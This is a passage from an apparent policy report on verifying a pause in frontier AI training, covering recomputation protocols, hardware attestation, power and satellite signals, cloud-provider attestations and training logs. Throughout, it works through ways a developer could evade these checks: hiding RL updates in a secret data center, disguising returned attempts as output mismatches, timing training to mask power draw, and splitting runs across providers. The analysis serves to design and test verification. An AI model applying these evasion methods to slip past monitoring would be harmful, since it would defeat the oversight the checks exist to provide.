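To show that its work has this property, the developer first gives the inspector a fingerprint of *P*. Network taps record hashes of the traffic, as in ordinary recomputation. The developer divides the traffic into jobs, and the inspector picks some at random. The developer reruns each one on a separate machine that starts with only *P* and the job's input. The job passes if the machine stays within the limits and the hash of its output matches the recorded one. The inspector needs to see only sizes, running times and hashes, whereas in ordinary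 recomputation someone has to study the declared program to make sure it is not a training program.

To illustrate the argument that a frontier run would fail, suppose the input limit is 4 MB, enough for about a million tokens of text, and a developer wants to train a trillion-weight model on a trillion tokens. If the developer submits the whole run as one job, the text alone is 4 TB, a million times the limit. The run also takes about three million times as much computation as having the same model read a million tokens.

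The developer might instead submit many short stretches of training as separate jobs, so that the text in each one fits within the input limit. But each stretch has to continue from the training state produced by the last one, and *P* contains only the original weights, so the developer would have to include that state in the input. At 8 to 16 bytes per weight, the range that Lucid Computing uses, the state would take up 8 to 16 TB, or two to four million times the limit. Leaving it in the original machine's memory wouldn't help, because the separate machine could not reproduce the output without it.

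According to the paper, the protocol would block even training algorithms designed to defeat it. This assumes that nobody will find a way to compress the progress of a frontier run into a few megabytes, which seems fairly safe for now because the gap is a factor of a million or more. But developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the additional weights fit in the input, each round of fine-tuning could pass as an ordinary job.

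The protocol also fails if some traffic bypasses the taps, or if honest jobs give different results so often that inspectors have to ignore mismatches. *P* must also stay fixed. If a developer could register new models at any time, it could register every checkpoint of an RL run, and all the attempts generated from them would pass. The parties should therefore agree on the list of permitted models before a pause starts.

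### Hardware attestation

Some chips can report what software they are running. A protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. An inspector then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, and learns which program is running without seeing the data it processes.

An approved program can still do something the inspector would object to. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) examines this problem in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system that uses attestation to assure customers that Apple's servers handle their data privately. The paper describes two programs that develop a raw photograph and return identical pictures. One also uses the photograph to calculate an update to a model's weights and saves the result. If both programs are on the approved list and the customer checks only whether a program is listed, both pass,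 and the training takes place without any failure in the cryptography.

Inspectors can deal with this by reading the source code of every program before approving it, and again after each update. They must also trust the company that made the chip. The working draft on low-trust verification expresses doubt that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, or even their own.

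*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and that both sides can examine, which would address part of the trust problem. A more radical option is a chip that could not train at all because the weights of one model are built into the metal. MIRI considers this possible in theory but extremely restrictive, since manufacturers would need a special process and model designs are still changing quickly.

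### Reinforcement learning and the thresholds for stopping it

RL is the hardest case for all these methods because most of the computation is inference. Clymer describes how a developer could exploit this by generating the model's attempts on its declared servers and calculating the updates in a secret data center with about 5% of its compute. He thinks it would be hard to rule out that a country is hiding that share of its compute. He says intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15%, though chips are probably easier to count.

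The developer would send the new weights to the declared servers in 3 GB parts. Each transfer would take about eight hours, so the developer could update the model about 120 times in six weeks. It would send the attempts back to the secret data center disguised as the 1% of outputs that never match. Losing the other 99% of attempts would do little harm, because most attempts teach a model very little and the developer would send back the most useful ones.

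To be confident of substantially slowing such a run, Clymer would want at least one of three measures.

| Measure | Threshold | Effect on the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Accounts for more than 95% of computation | Too few declared chips are free to generate attempts |
| Memory erasure | Every few minutes | New weights disappear before the transfer is complete |
| Recomputation | Hidden outputs below 0.01% of traffic | Too few attempts reach the secret data center |

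For a proof of work or memory, inspectors rerun a sample of customer requests, measure how much chip time or memory they need, and estimate the total for all requests. If that total nearly equals the servers' capacity, little is left for anything else.

Clymer wrote that, to his knowledge, "no one has prototyped verification demos that reach these thresholds". He later added that developing the measures at short notice was feasible after all and that he expected some prototypes within a few months. He was most optimistic about proof of memory and recomputation. Amodo Design's wipe takes 43 minutes, which is far too slow to repeat every few minutes, and a mismatch rate of 1% is a hundred times his threshold for recomputation. FlashProve could in principle remove the mismatches, but only for short texts and for services that use whole-number models.

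He thinks that if governments did reach one of the thresholds, developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around it. He would not count on that year if AI systems were already doing much of the research.

Classifying workloads and capping bandwidth are therefore weak against RL on their own. Frequent erasure, accurate recomputation and proofs of compartmentalization could all catch a developer that keeps changing the weights on its declared servers. But a developer could leave the weights unchanged, generate attempts with its declared model during the pause and train on them afterwards. Generating the attempts is genuine inference, so it would pass every check described here. An inspector would have to find out where the outputs went, for example by checking the compute ledger entry that records whether an output feeds into training. Scher raises a similar problem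 with research, because a permitted model on a monitored chip could be helping to design a forbidden one.

| Method | Readiness | Cost to normal service | What remains undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Sensors exist, but a determined developer may be able to mislead them | Low, apart from investigating false alarms | Disguised training and most of an RL run |
| Bandwidth limits | The parts exist, but Lucid Computing has not yet built its design | New network layout, with tools moved outside the pods | RL, smaller models and training that needs little communication |
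| Memory erasure | Tests on a few machines | 43 minutes per wipe, or over 24 hours with disks | Training state that moves or finishes between wipes, or fits in unerased memory |
| Taps with recomputation | Designs and early prototypes | Taps, guards and a sealed facility, with a target below 10% of hardware cost | Anything hidden among honest mismatches, and attempts saved for later |
| Proofs of compartmentalization | Published protocols that depend on reliable taps | Taps, machines for reruns and reproducible software | Small fine-tuning jobs, and attempts saved for later |
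| Provable inference | Research prototype for texts up to 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times the chip time for each proved request | Any work for which nobody asks for a proof |
| Hardware attestation | Some current chips support it, but rival governments may not trust them | Review of every software version | Training inside an approved program, and chips that send no reports |

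## Power draw, satellite images and other signals from outside

Network taps, memory wipes and cryptographic proofs all need the developer's cooperation, which a rival or a foreign government may never get. But either could photograph a data center from orbit, read the permits its owner filed, and perhaps find out how much electricity it uses. These sources give fairly good evidence of how many chips a site can run, but much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing.

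### Buildings, permits and purchases

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, but analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less to count the fans.

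Satellite images can expose false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

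Permits show what an owner plans to install. In the United States, backup generators and gas turbines normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list their number and size. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. The local utility had also published the capacity of a substation planned for the site, which was 150 MW. A later satellite image showed another substation of about the same size, so analysts could infer that the site was due to receive roughly another 150 MW.

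Chip sales are another sign of growth, but they don't show when the chips are put to use. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and use, twice as long as a six-week pause.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. It first calculates the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment:

**IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

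A cooling unit's type and the number and size of its fans indicate its capacity. The estimate of IT power from this capacity excludes an overhead for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by about 1.4 for others, gives the maximum power of the whole site. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

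At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Epoch AI's model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit. Other estimates are less accurate. Judging by specifications for cooling products, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it identified the equipment correctly. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimated 1,000 MW, the true value would usually be between 710 and 1,400 MW.

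Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Combining several kinds of evidence helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. The table shows the four largest sites for which it gives both power and computing capacity, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

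| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |

These estimates could be a rough check on a developer's chip census. If a developer declared only half of its chips, the difference would probably be noticeable. But if it declared 500,000 of its 550,000 chips, like the hypothetical developer, the difference would be well within the margin of error.

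The list also covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Even when a site's capacity is clear, it may not be clear who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind's use of that site as "speculative", and rental agreements between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. An outsider who wanted to follow Anthropic's delay in December could start with New Carlisle, but would not know which other sites Anthropic was renting or how much of each.

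### Detecting whether a site is running

A site's power capacity is the most it can draw, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of that because of idle time and maintenance. Ordinary satellite photographs show little about how busy a finished site is. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the visible signs of activity may be limited to vehicles, which indicate only that staff are probably there.

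Thermal images record heat instead of reflected sunlight. Friedland (2025) explored using free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite to assess the temperature of data centers. Commercial satellites can provide more detail. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company claims the image reveals activity in near real time. DataCentreNews UK reports that a planned group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

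A thermal image could plausibly distinguish a running site from one that has been off for days. Detecting a 10% drop in load would be much harder, because weather and fan speed also affect a cooling unit's temperature. Heat also doesn't show what the computers are doing. The Rockdale site, for example, mines bitcoin, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts its consumption at 700 MW.

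The utility's billing meter measures a site's electrical load directly. A government could require the utility to hand over the readings, but a rival company would normally have no right to see them. Some sites also generate electricity with their own gas turbines, so investigators would have to add the turbines' output to the meter readings.

### The power signature of training

Power readings taken many times a second could contain more information, because large training runs make a site's load rise and fall in a recognizable way. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and may draw little more than an idle chip while it waits to combine its results with those of other chips. The chips do this in step, so their changes in power draw add up. Customers' requests arrive independently, so inference load usually changes more smoothly.

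*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. Most of the variation in power draw repeated every third of a second to every five seconds (0.2 to 3 Hz). The researchers write that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest scale. Power draw also drops, less often, when the software saves a checkpoint.

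Ordinary utility records would miss these cycles in power draw. Utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and a 15-minute average covers between 180 and 2,700 cycles. A meter would need to take more than six readings a second to follow the fastest ones.

### Why the signature is fading

Utilities have a strong reason to make developers remove the signature. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings in demand can also damage equipment by matching the natural frequencies of long transmission lines or turbine shafts. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when its operators took it out of service. Choukse and colleagues put the source of that disturbance at about 200 MW and warn that the synchronized load of a large training job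 could be much greater.

They describe three ways to smooth the load.

| Method | How it works | Cost | What may remain visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Software gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever the load drops | Under 5% of training performance in Microsoft's version, plus wasted energy | Little, if the software reacts quickly enough |
| Power floor | The chip's controller keeps its power above a set minimum | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power | Variation of at least 20% of rated power on Nvidia's GB200 |
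| Batteries in the racks | They charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks | Extra hardware, but little wasted energy | The start and end of a run, unless the batteries are very large |

Smoothing is already in use. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that Oracle has adopted and tested on real training jobs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports results for similar software on a large training cluster. Larger batteries that serve a whole site are less mature, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes designing their controls as an open challenge.

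Running several jobs at once also weakens the signature. If a site replaces one large run with 16 equal ones that start at unrelated moments, their peaks and dips partly cancel out. The combined swing is typically a quarter (1/√16) of what it would be if all the chips worked in step. RL weakens the signature further, because chips that are generating attempts don't have to work in step.

A steady power load is no evidence that training has stopped. Regular swings in power draw are better evidence that a large synchronized job is running, but they don't identify the model or the size of the whole run. If a pause allows some training, the permitted jobs could produce the same pattern.

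### A 10²⁶ FLOP run at a gigawatt site

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP during a 42-day pause, and each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The number of chips it needs is:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.63 million seconds) ≈ 69,000**

The run's chips draw about 96 MW in total, at 1.4 kW each including cooling. The total depends on the type of chip. If overhead adds 30% to Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, the same run would take roughly 70 MW at Abilene and 115 MW at New Carlisle.

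The power draw of a site built for this run alone would fall from nearly full load to almost nothing if the developer stopped the run and switched off the chips. An outsider with a meter or a few thermal images could easily notice. At a 1 GW site, the run's 96 MW is less than a tenth of capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that the load from customers there rises from 500 MW at night to 700 MW in the afternoon. With the run, the site draws between 596 and 796 MW. If the run stops and nothing replaces it, hourly readings will show the nightly minimum falling by 96 MW. But if customer demand grows by about 16% at the same time, average consumption will not change.

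The developer could also train mainly at night, on chips that customers aren't using. If customer load varies evenly around 600 MW and peaks at 700 MW in the afternoon, an average of 100 MW is spare, which is enough for the whole run. The meter would then show a nearly constant 700 MW. An investigator might wonder why the daily cycle had disappeared, but the developer could offer customers cheaper overnight service and cite that as the reason.

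If the site's power draw isn't smoothed, a fast meter might reveal a training run through swings in the load. If each chip's draw repeatedly fell from 700 to 140 watts, the site's load would change by about 39 MW each time. A 15-minute average would hide these swings.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in the specimen clause, would need only 9.6 MW, or about 1% of the site's capacity. Larger runs are easier to see. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 3.5 GW at 1.4 kW each. If a developer stopped such a run and left the chips idle, outsiders would almost certainly notice.

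### Chips that stay busy during a pause

A developer that pauses training has little reason to leave its chips idle. The Information reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand, so chips freed from pretraining could go to serving customers. Safety work also uses chips. Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring during its August pause added about 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

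A steady load is very weak evidence of cheating, because a pause need not reduce a site's power use. Suppose an honest developer would keep its load steady 90% of the time and a cheating one 95% of the time. If an observer initially thought honesty and cheating equally likely, seeing a steady load should raise their estimate of the probability of cheating only from 50% to 51%. A falling load does not prove compliance either, because the developer might be repairing the site or might have moved the training run elsewhere.

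The evidence is much stronger if the developer has promised to keep certain chips switched off, as the specimen clause requires for new ones. If all the new chips were in one separate building, a meter reading near zero would show that they were off, and repeated thermal images could support this. Chips that are switched off can't run pretraining, RL or small experiments, so nobody would have to examine the developer's code or decide what counts as training.

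Without such a promise, outside signals can show that a site exists, that its capacity is growing or, with good power data, that it is idle. They can't show which model is on a busy site's chips, or whether those chips are training a model at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods. It gives a larger role to power sensors inside the data center, though these still have unsolved technical problems.

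## Attestations from cloud providers, including those that own part of the developer

Satellite images can show roughly how much power Amazon's New Carlisle data center could use, but Amazon can look up which customer each rack serves and how much electricity the rack is drawing. A cloud company could put such information into a provider attestation, a signed statement about what a customer did or did not do on its machines. But Amazon would be vouching for Anthropic, and it owns about a seventh of that company.

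*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies this role and compares it to that of banks, which identify their customers, keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones. Few companies own clusters large enough for frontier training, so a government would have far fewer providers to supervise than it has banks.

### What a provider can see, infer and not know

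Providers already collect much of the relevant data to bill customers and keep their machines running. The account below comes from Heim and colleagues, who drew on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Source | Can the customer mislead the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips reserved, and for how long | Billing records | Hardly or not at all |
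| Power draw, traffic between servers, which servers have fast links | Data center operations | Yes, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Monitoring tools that only some providers use | Yes, in the same way |
| Whether a large job is pretraining or inference, and roughly how many FLOP it took | Inference from the rows above | Yes, by disguising the job |
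| Which model, which data and for what purpose | The customer's code and files, which providers normally may not open | The provider has only the customer's word |
| Work at another provider | None | The provider has only the customer's word |

The fourth row has the same weaknesses as workload classification by inspectors. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers have distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but mostly on standardized jobs that the researchers ran themselves. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

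Billing records are hard to falsify, but they show what a customer reserved, which may differ from what it used. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the spending in a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference, so its bill for December could be the same whether the chips trained a model, served customers or stood idle. An attestation about a pause therefore also needs power and network records.

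A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's FLOP from the number of chips rented, but this limit is useful only for small customers. For a customer with 400,000 chips, the limit over six weeks is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too high to rule out any training run of interest. A large provider also has to report how the chips are connected. If it has disabled the fast links between groups of 2,000 chips, each group could perform at most about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period, although groups may still cooperate over slower connections.

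Some suppliers know less than a cloud provider does. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic, and a company that only leases out equipment can count what it delivered without knowing how the customer uses it. CNA reports that Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centers and directly leased chips. As it does, fewer outside companies may be able to observe its work.

### The American rules on customer identification

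In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave cloud companies a small part of the role that Heim and colleagues describe. Providers were to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also required companies to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Early in 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics objected that the rule would do little to stop cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage abroad.

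The order required American developers to report their own large training runs but included no method for checking those reports. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to identify large domestic customers too, so that the government could compare the providers' records with the developers' reports.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The identity checks also rested on an order from his first term, which he left in place, but that order concerns foreign customers. Even if all these rules had been in force, Amazon would not have had to report what Anthropic, an American company, was doing on Amazon's chips. An attestation about a pause therefore has to be either voluntary or required by a contract or a new law.

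### The content of a useful attestation

The specimen attestation below covers the same six weeks as the specimen clause for a pause. Northfield is a fictional cloud company that rents 400,000 H100-equivalents to the developer.

| Element | Specimen wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "All AI chips that Northfield or its affiliates made available to the Developer, its affiliates or anyone acting for them, at the sites in Annex A" | A statement about one account would miss chips rented under another name |
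| Period | "00:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 to 24:00 UTC on 11 April 2027" | Gaps between two providers' periods would leave hours that nobody covers |
| Quantities | "403.2 million GPU-hours: 60.5 million switched off, 24.7 million idle and 318.0 million in use. The most chips in use at once was 335,000" | The assessor can compare these with the developer's compute ledger |
| Layout | "Cluster 3, with 60,000 H100-equivalents, was off throughout. Elsewhere, fast links joined at most 2,000 of them" | This is the nearest Northfield can come to excluding a large run without reading code |
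| Method | "Figures come from power meters and network switches that the Developer cannot alter. Annex B lists conversion ratios and known errors" | The assessor can test the figures against the original readings |
| Exclusions | "Northfield did not examine code, data or models. It does not know of the Developer's work elsewhere" | Readers will not mistake the statement for proof of a pause |
| Signatory | "The head of data center operations, who has no role in Northfield's own AI models. Northfield owns 12% of the Developer" | Readers know who is responsible and what the company stands to gain |
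| Liability | "Northfield is liable to the parties named in Annex C if it knew, or should have known, that this statement was false" | Without named parties, it may be unclear who could sue |

The specimen attestation contains no statement that the developer did no training, because Northfield could not know whether that was true. A provider that signed such a statement would be repeating what its customer had told it.

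Liability is of limited use if the statement is vague. Anthropic's October prospectus, as quoted by techtrenches.dev, said only that the company had "recently" delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The sentence gives no start date or number of chips, so it would be true of many different schedules.

### Adding up several providers

Anthropic has at least seven large compute suppliers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. Each of them could vouch only for its own chips, so an assessor would have to add their statements together and compare the total with the chip census. For a hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents, the sum might look like this:

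| Source | H100-equivalents | GPU-hours in 42 days | Who vouches for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 400,000 | 403.2 million | Northfield |
| Provider B | 300,000 | 302.4 million | Provider B |
| Provider C | 120,000 | 121.0 million | Provider C |
| The developer's own sites | 180,000 | 181.4 million | Only the developer |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,008.0 million | |

The total can match the census and still be wrong if two companies list the same chips. Suppose Northfield rents 60,000 of its chips from Provider C and both list them. The statements and the developer's declaration then cover only 940,000 different chips, and another 60,000 that nobody has listed could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the pause. The providers therefore need to identify chips by serial number, or at least by building, and use the same ratios to convert between types of chip.

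A developer could also move one run from provider to provider. If it trained on 100,000 chips for two weeks at each of three companies, each would see about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the whole run would total 1.45 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid automatic reports. They recommend that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. At this rate, the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so two weeks of it should be reason enough to question the other providers.

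Every statement also has to be correct, because none can be used to check another. If seven providers each had an independent 95% chance of giving a correct statement, the chance that all seven were correct would be about 70%.

Financial filings can help identify the providers but are a poor guide to the number of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each group of chips and the units of capacity in its agreement with Amazon, so an outsider can't convert dollars into GPU-hours.

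The list of names may not be complete either. Kahawatungu puts the named contracts in the October prospectus at roughly $637 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a week later Anthropic gave its total purchase commitments and leases as $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* lists $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments outside that total. These figures may cover different things, so the gap does not prove that a supplier is missing, but an assessor should ask Anthropic for a complete, signed list.

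### Who owns and supplies whom

The largest cloud companies have invested in the developers whose conduct they would attest to. The Anthropic figures below come mainly from press reports of its prospectus and the prospectus's amendments. The OpenAI figures come from company announcements between October 2025 and February 2026, and later funding has probably changed Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI.

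| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's compute contract | Stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's compute contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | At least $110 billion | Up to $50 billion invested | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | About $121 billion | None known | Some cloud capacity, on undisclosed terms |
| Microsoft | Part of a $26 billion share purchase by technology companies | $44.9 billion | About 27% | $250 billion |
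| Nvidia | $10 billion of the same purchase | Supplies chips, largely through cloud companies | $30 billion invested | Supplies chips, largely through cloud companies |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon's and Google's stakes after the November share sale. Amazon's would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes, a form of loan, into shares. Nvidia's $10 billion appears in Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, and Microsoft's commitment appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

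Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board either. Amazon could not order Anthropic to train in secret or to stop training, but it gains as much from a rise in the share price as a voting investor would.

Some suppliers are also lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, normally at 9% interest, instead of cash for chip rent. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in installments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Anthropic acknowledged in a draft prospectus that its dependence on a few suppliers "could give rise to conflicts of interest" (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026).

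### What a provider gains and loses

An investor gains if a hidden run gives the developer a better model. Asianet Newsable calculates that each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. At $74, the middle of the price range before the listing, a 10% rise would be worth about $14 billion. The investor also gains if the market reacts well to a pause, as it may have done on the day of Amodei's essay. It would therefore gain most if everyone believed the developer had paused while training continued undetected.

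A provider would probably lose little rent during a real six-week pause, so it would have little financial reason to resist one. Anthropic's contract with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, or $1.3 billion over six weeks, and Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. CNA reports that the deals with xAI, now SpaceXAI, were largely cancelable, but only with 90 days' notice. Revenue from short-term contracts is more at risk because Anthropic could let some of them lapse. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to Rijo.

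A short pause might increase a provider's income. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms and keep a fee, which Reuters estimated at about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic moved chips from pretraining to serving customers, the providers would collect more fees. But a pause of a year or more would give the developer less reason to order new data centers, because it wouldn't be training larger models.

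Competition gives some providers a reason to expose cheating. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power while SpaceX developed rival models. SpaceX could damage a competitor by reporting signs of forbidden training, though it would also risk losing a very large customer. Rivalry could also tempt it to exaggerate weak evidence or study the customer's records for its own benefit. Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

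These incentives do not fully offset each other, and nobody appears to have measured them. For Amazon and Google, the shares are probably the most serious problem during a short pause, because they are worth far more than six weeks of rent. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" wherever a provider and a developer have close ties. The main restraint is the legal and commercial damage from a false statement. Amazon has thousands of other customers who rely on its word, and its data center staff would have to stay silent for it to conceal training.

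### Remedies from financial auditing

American rules forbid an auditor to own shares in a company it audits. Applying this rule to cloud providers would disqualify Amazon and Google from reporting on Anthropic, and Microsoft from reporting on OpenAI, although these companies hold records that nobody else has. Auditors face a similar problem when a company's bank is also its lender. They ask the bank to confirm the company's balance, then form their own opinion. A cloud provider could supply the records while an assessor with no stake in either company interprets them. This would keep a shareholder from making the judgment, though its bias could still affect the records it supplies.

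The provider should send its confirmation directly to the assessor. The Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said that a letter confirming almost €4 billion in an account was a forgery.

A provider would find it harder to slant its summary if the assessor also received the raw records. Meters and network switches could send their readings to the assessor automatically, or the provider could send a digital fingerprint of each day's records and hand over the originals on request. A provider that had invested in the developer could then no longer leave out a week that suggested training, and the assessor could check a rival provider's claim that ordinary traffic was a training run. The provider could still tamper with the meters. It would also have to keep the records from its own model developers, who could learn from them how a competitor works.

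A second assessor helps if the first is careless or depends on the developer for its fees. If each would miss a violation one time in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. If both worked from the same falsified meter readings, the second would add almost nothing. The second would do better to start from different evidence, such as the utility's electricity readings or the chip maker's delivery records.

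Penalties address the financial gain from lying, whether it comes from shares or rent. To deter a company that cares only about money, a penalty has to satisfy:

**penalty > gain from the false statement ÷ chance of detection**

If Amazon expected to gain $14 billion and thought it had a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $56 billion to deter it. A single hidden run would probably bring in much less, but ordinary fines still might not be enough. Personal liability could work better. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who willfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for attestations would apply to people who gain only a fraction of what the company does. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing providers, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the closest partnerships through competition law. Of these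 remedies, only limiting partnerships would remove the shared interest, but it would take far longer than a six-week pause.

### When the provider and the developer are one company

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers. If Google DeepMind paused, a statement from Google's cloud division would be a self-declaration, because both belong to the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by describing its use of chips as internal, but such rules can only require Google to report and do not create a second party with separate records.

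Chip manufacturers and utilities could still provide independent evidence, but it would not show what the chips computed. To find that out, an assessor would need access to Google's own meters, network switches and job records. Google would also be attesting to the conduct of Anthropic, which is its customer and competitor and which it partly owns. If both developers paused at once, Google would be attesting to its own pause and to the use of a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity.

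## Training logs, checkpoint hashes and proofs of learning

A developer's job records show which chips a job used and for how long. To find out what the job trained, an assessor also needs the training software's records. Developers already produce most of these because engineers need them to repair or repeat a run.

### What a training log holds

| Entry | What it records | What an auditor can compare it with |
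|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | The model's prediction error after each step | The error of a saved checkpoint on the same text |
| Data order | Which text the model saw at each step | Hashes of the data files |
| Settings | Model size, learning rate, number format | The training code and the original job request |
| Restarts | When the run failed, and which checkpoint it resumed from | Repair tickets and the scheduler's records |
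| Hardware use | Number of chips, hours, tokens per second | The scheduler, the cloud company's bill and electricity readings |

Suppose a log describes a permitted job that trained a model with 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4,200 GPU-hours at 40% utilization. If the scheduler assigned 1,000 chips to the job for ten hours, that is less than half of the 10,000 GPU-hours available. The job may have run inefficiently, at 17% utilization, or some of the chips may have been doing something else. The step times in the log can help distinguish the two, because an inefficient job has slow steps throughout.

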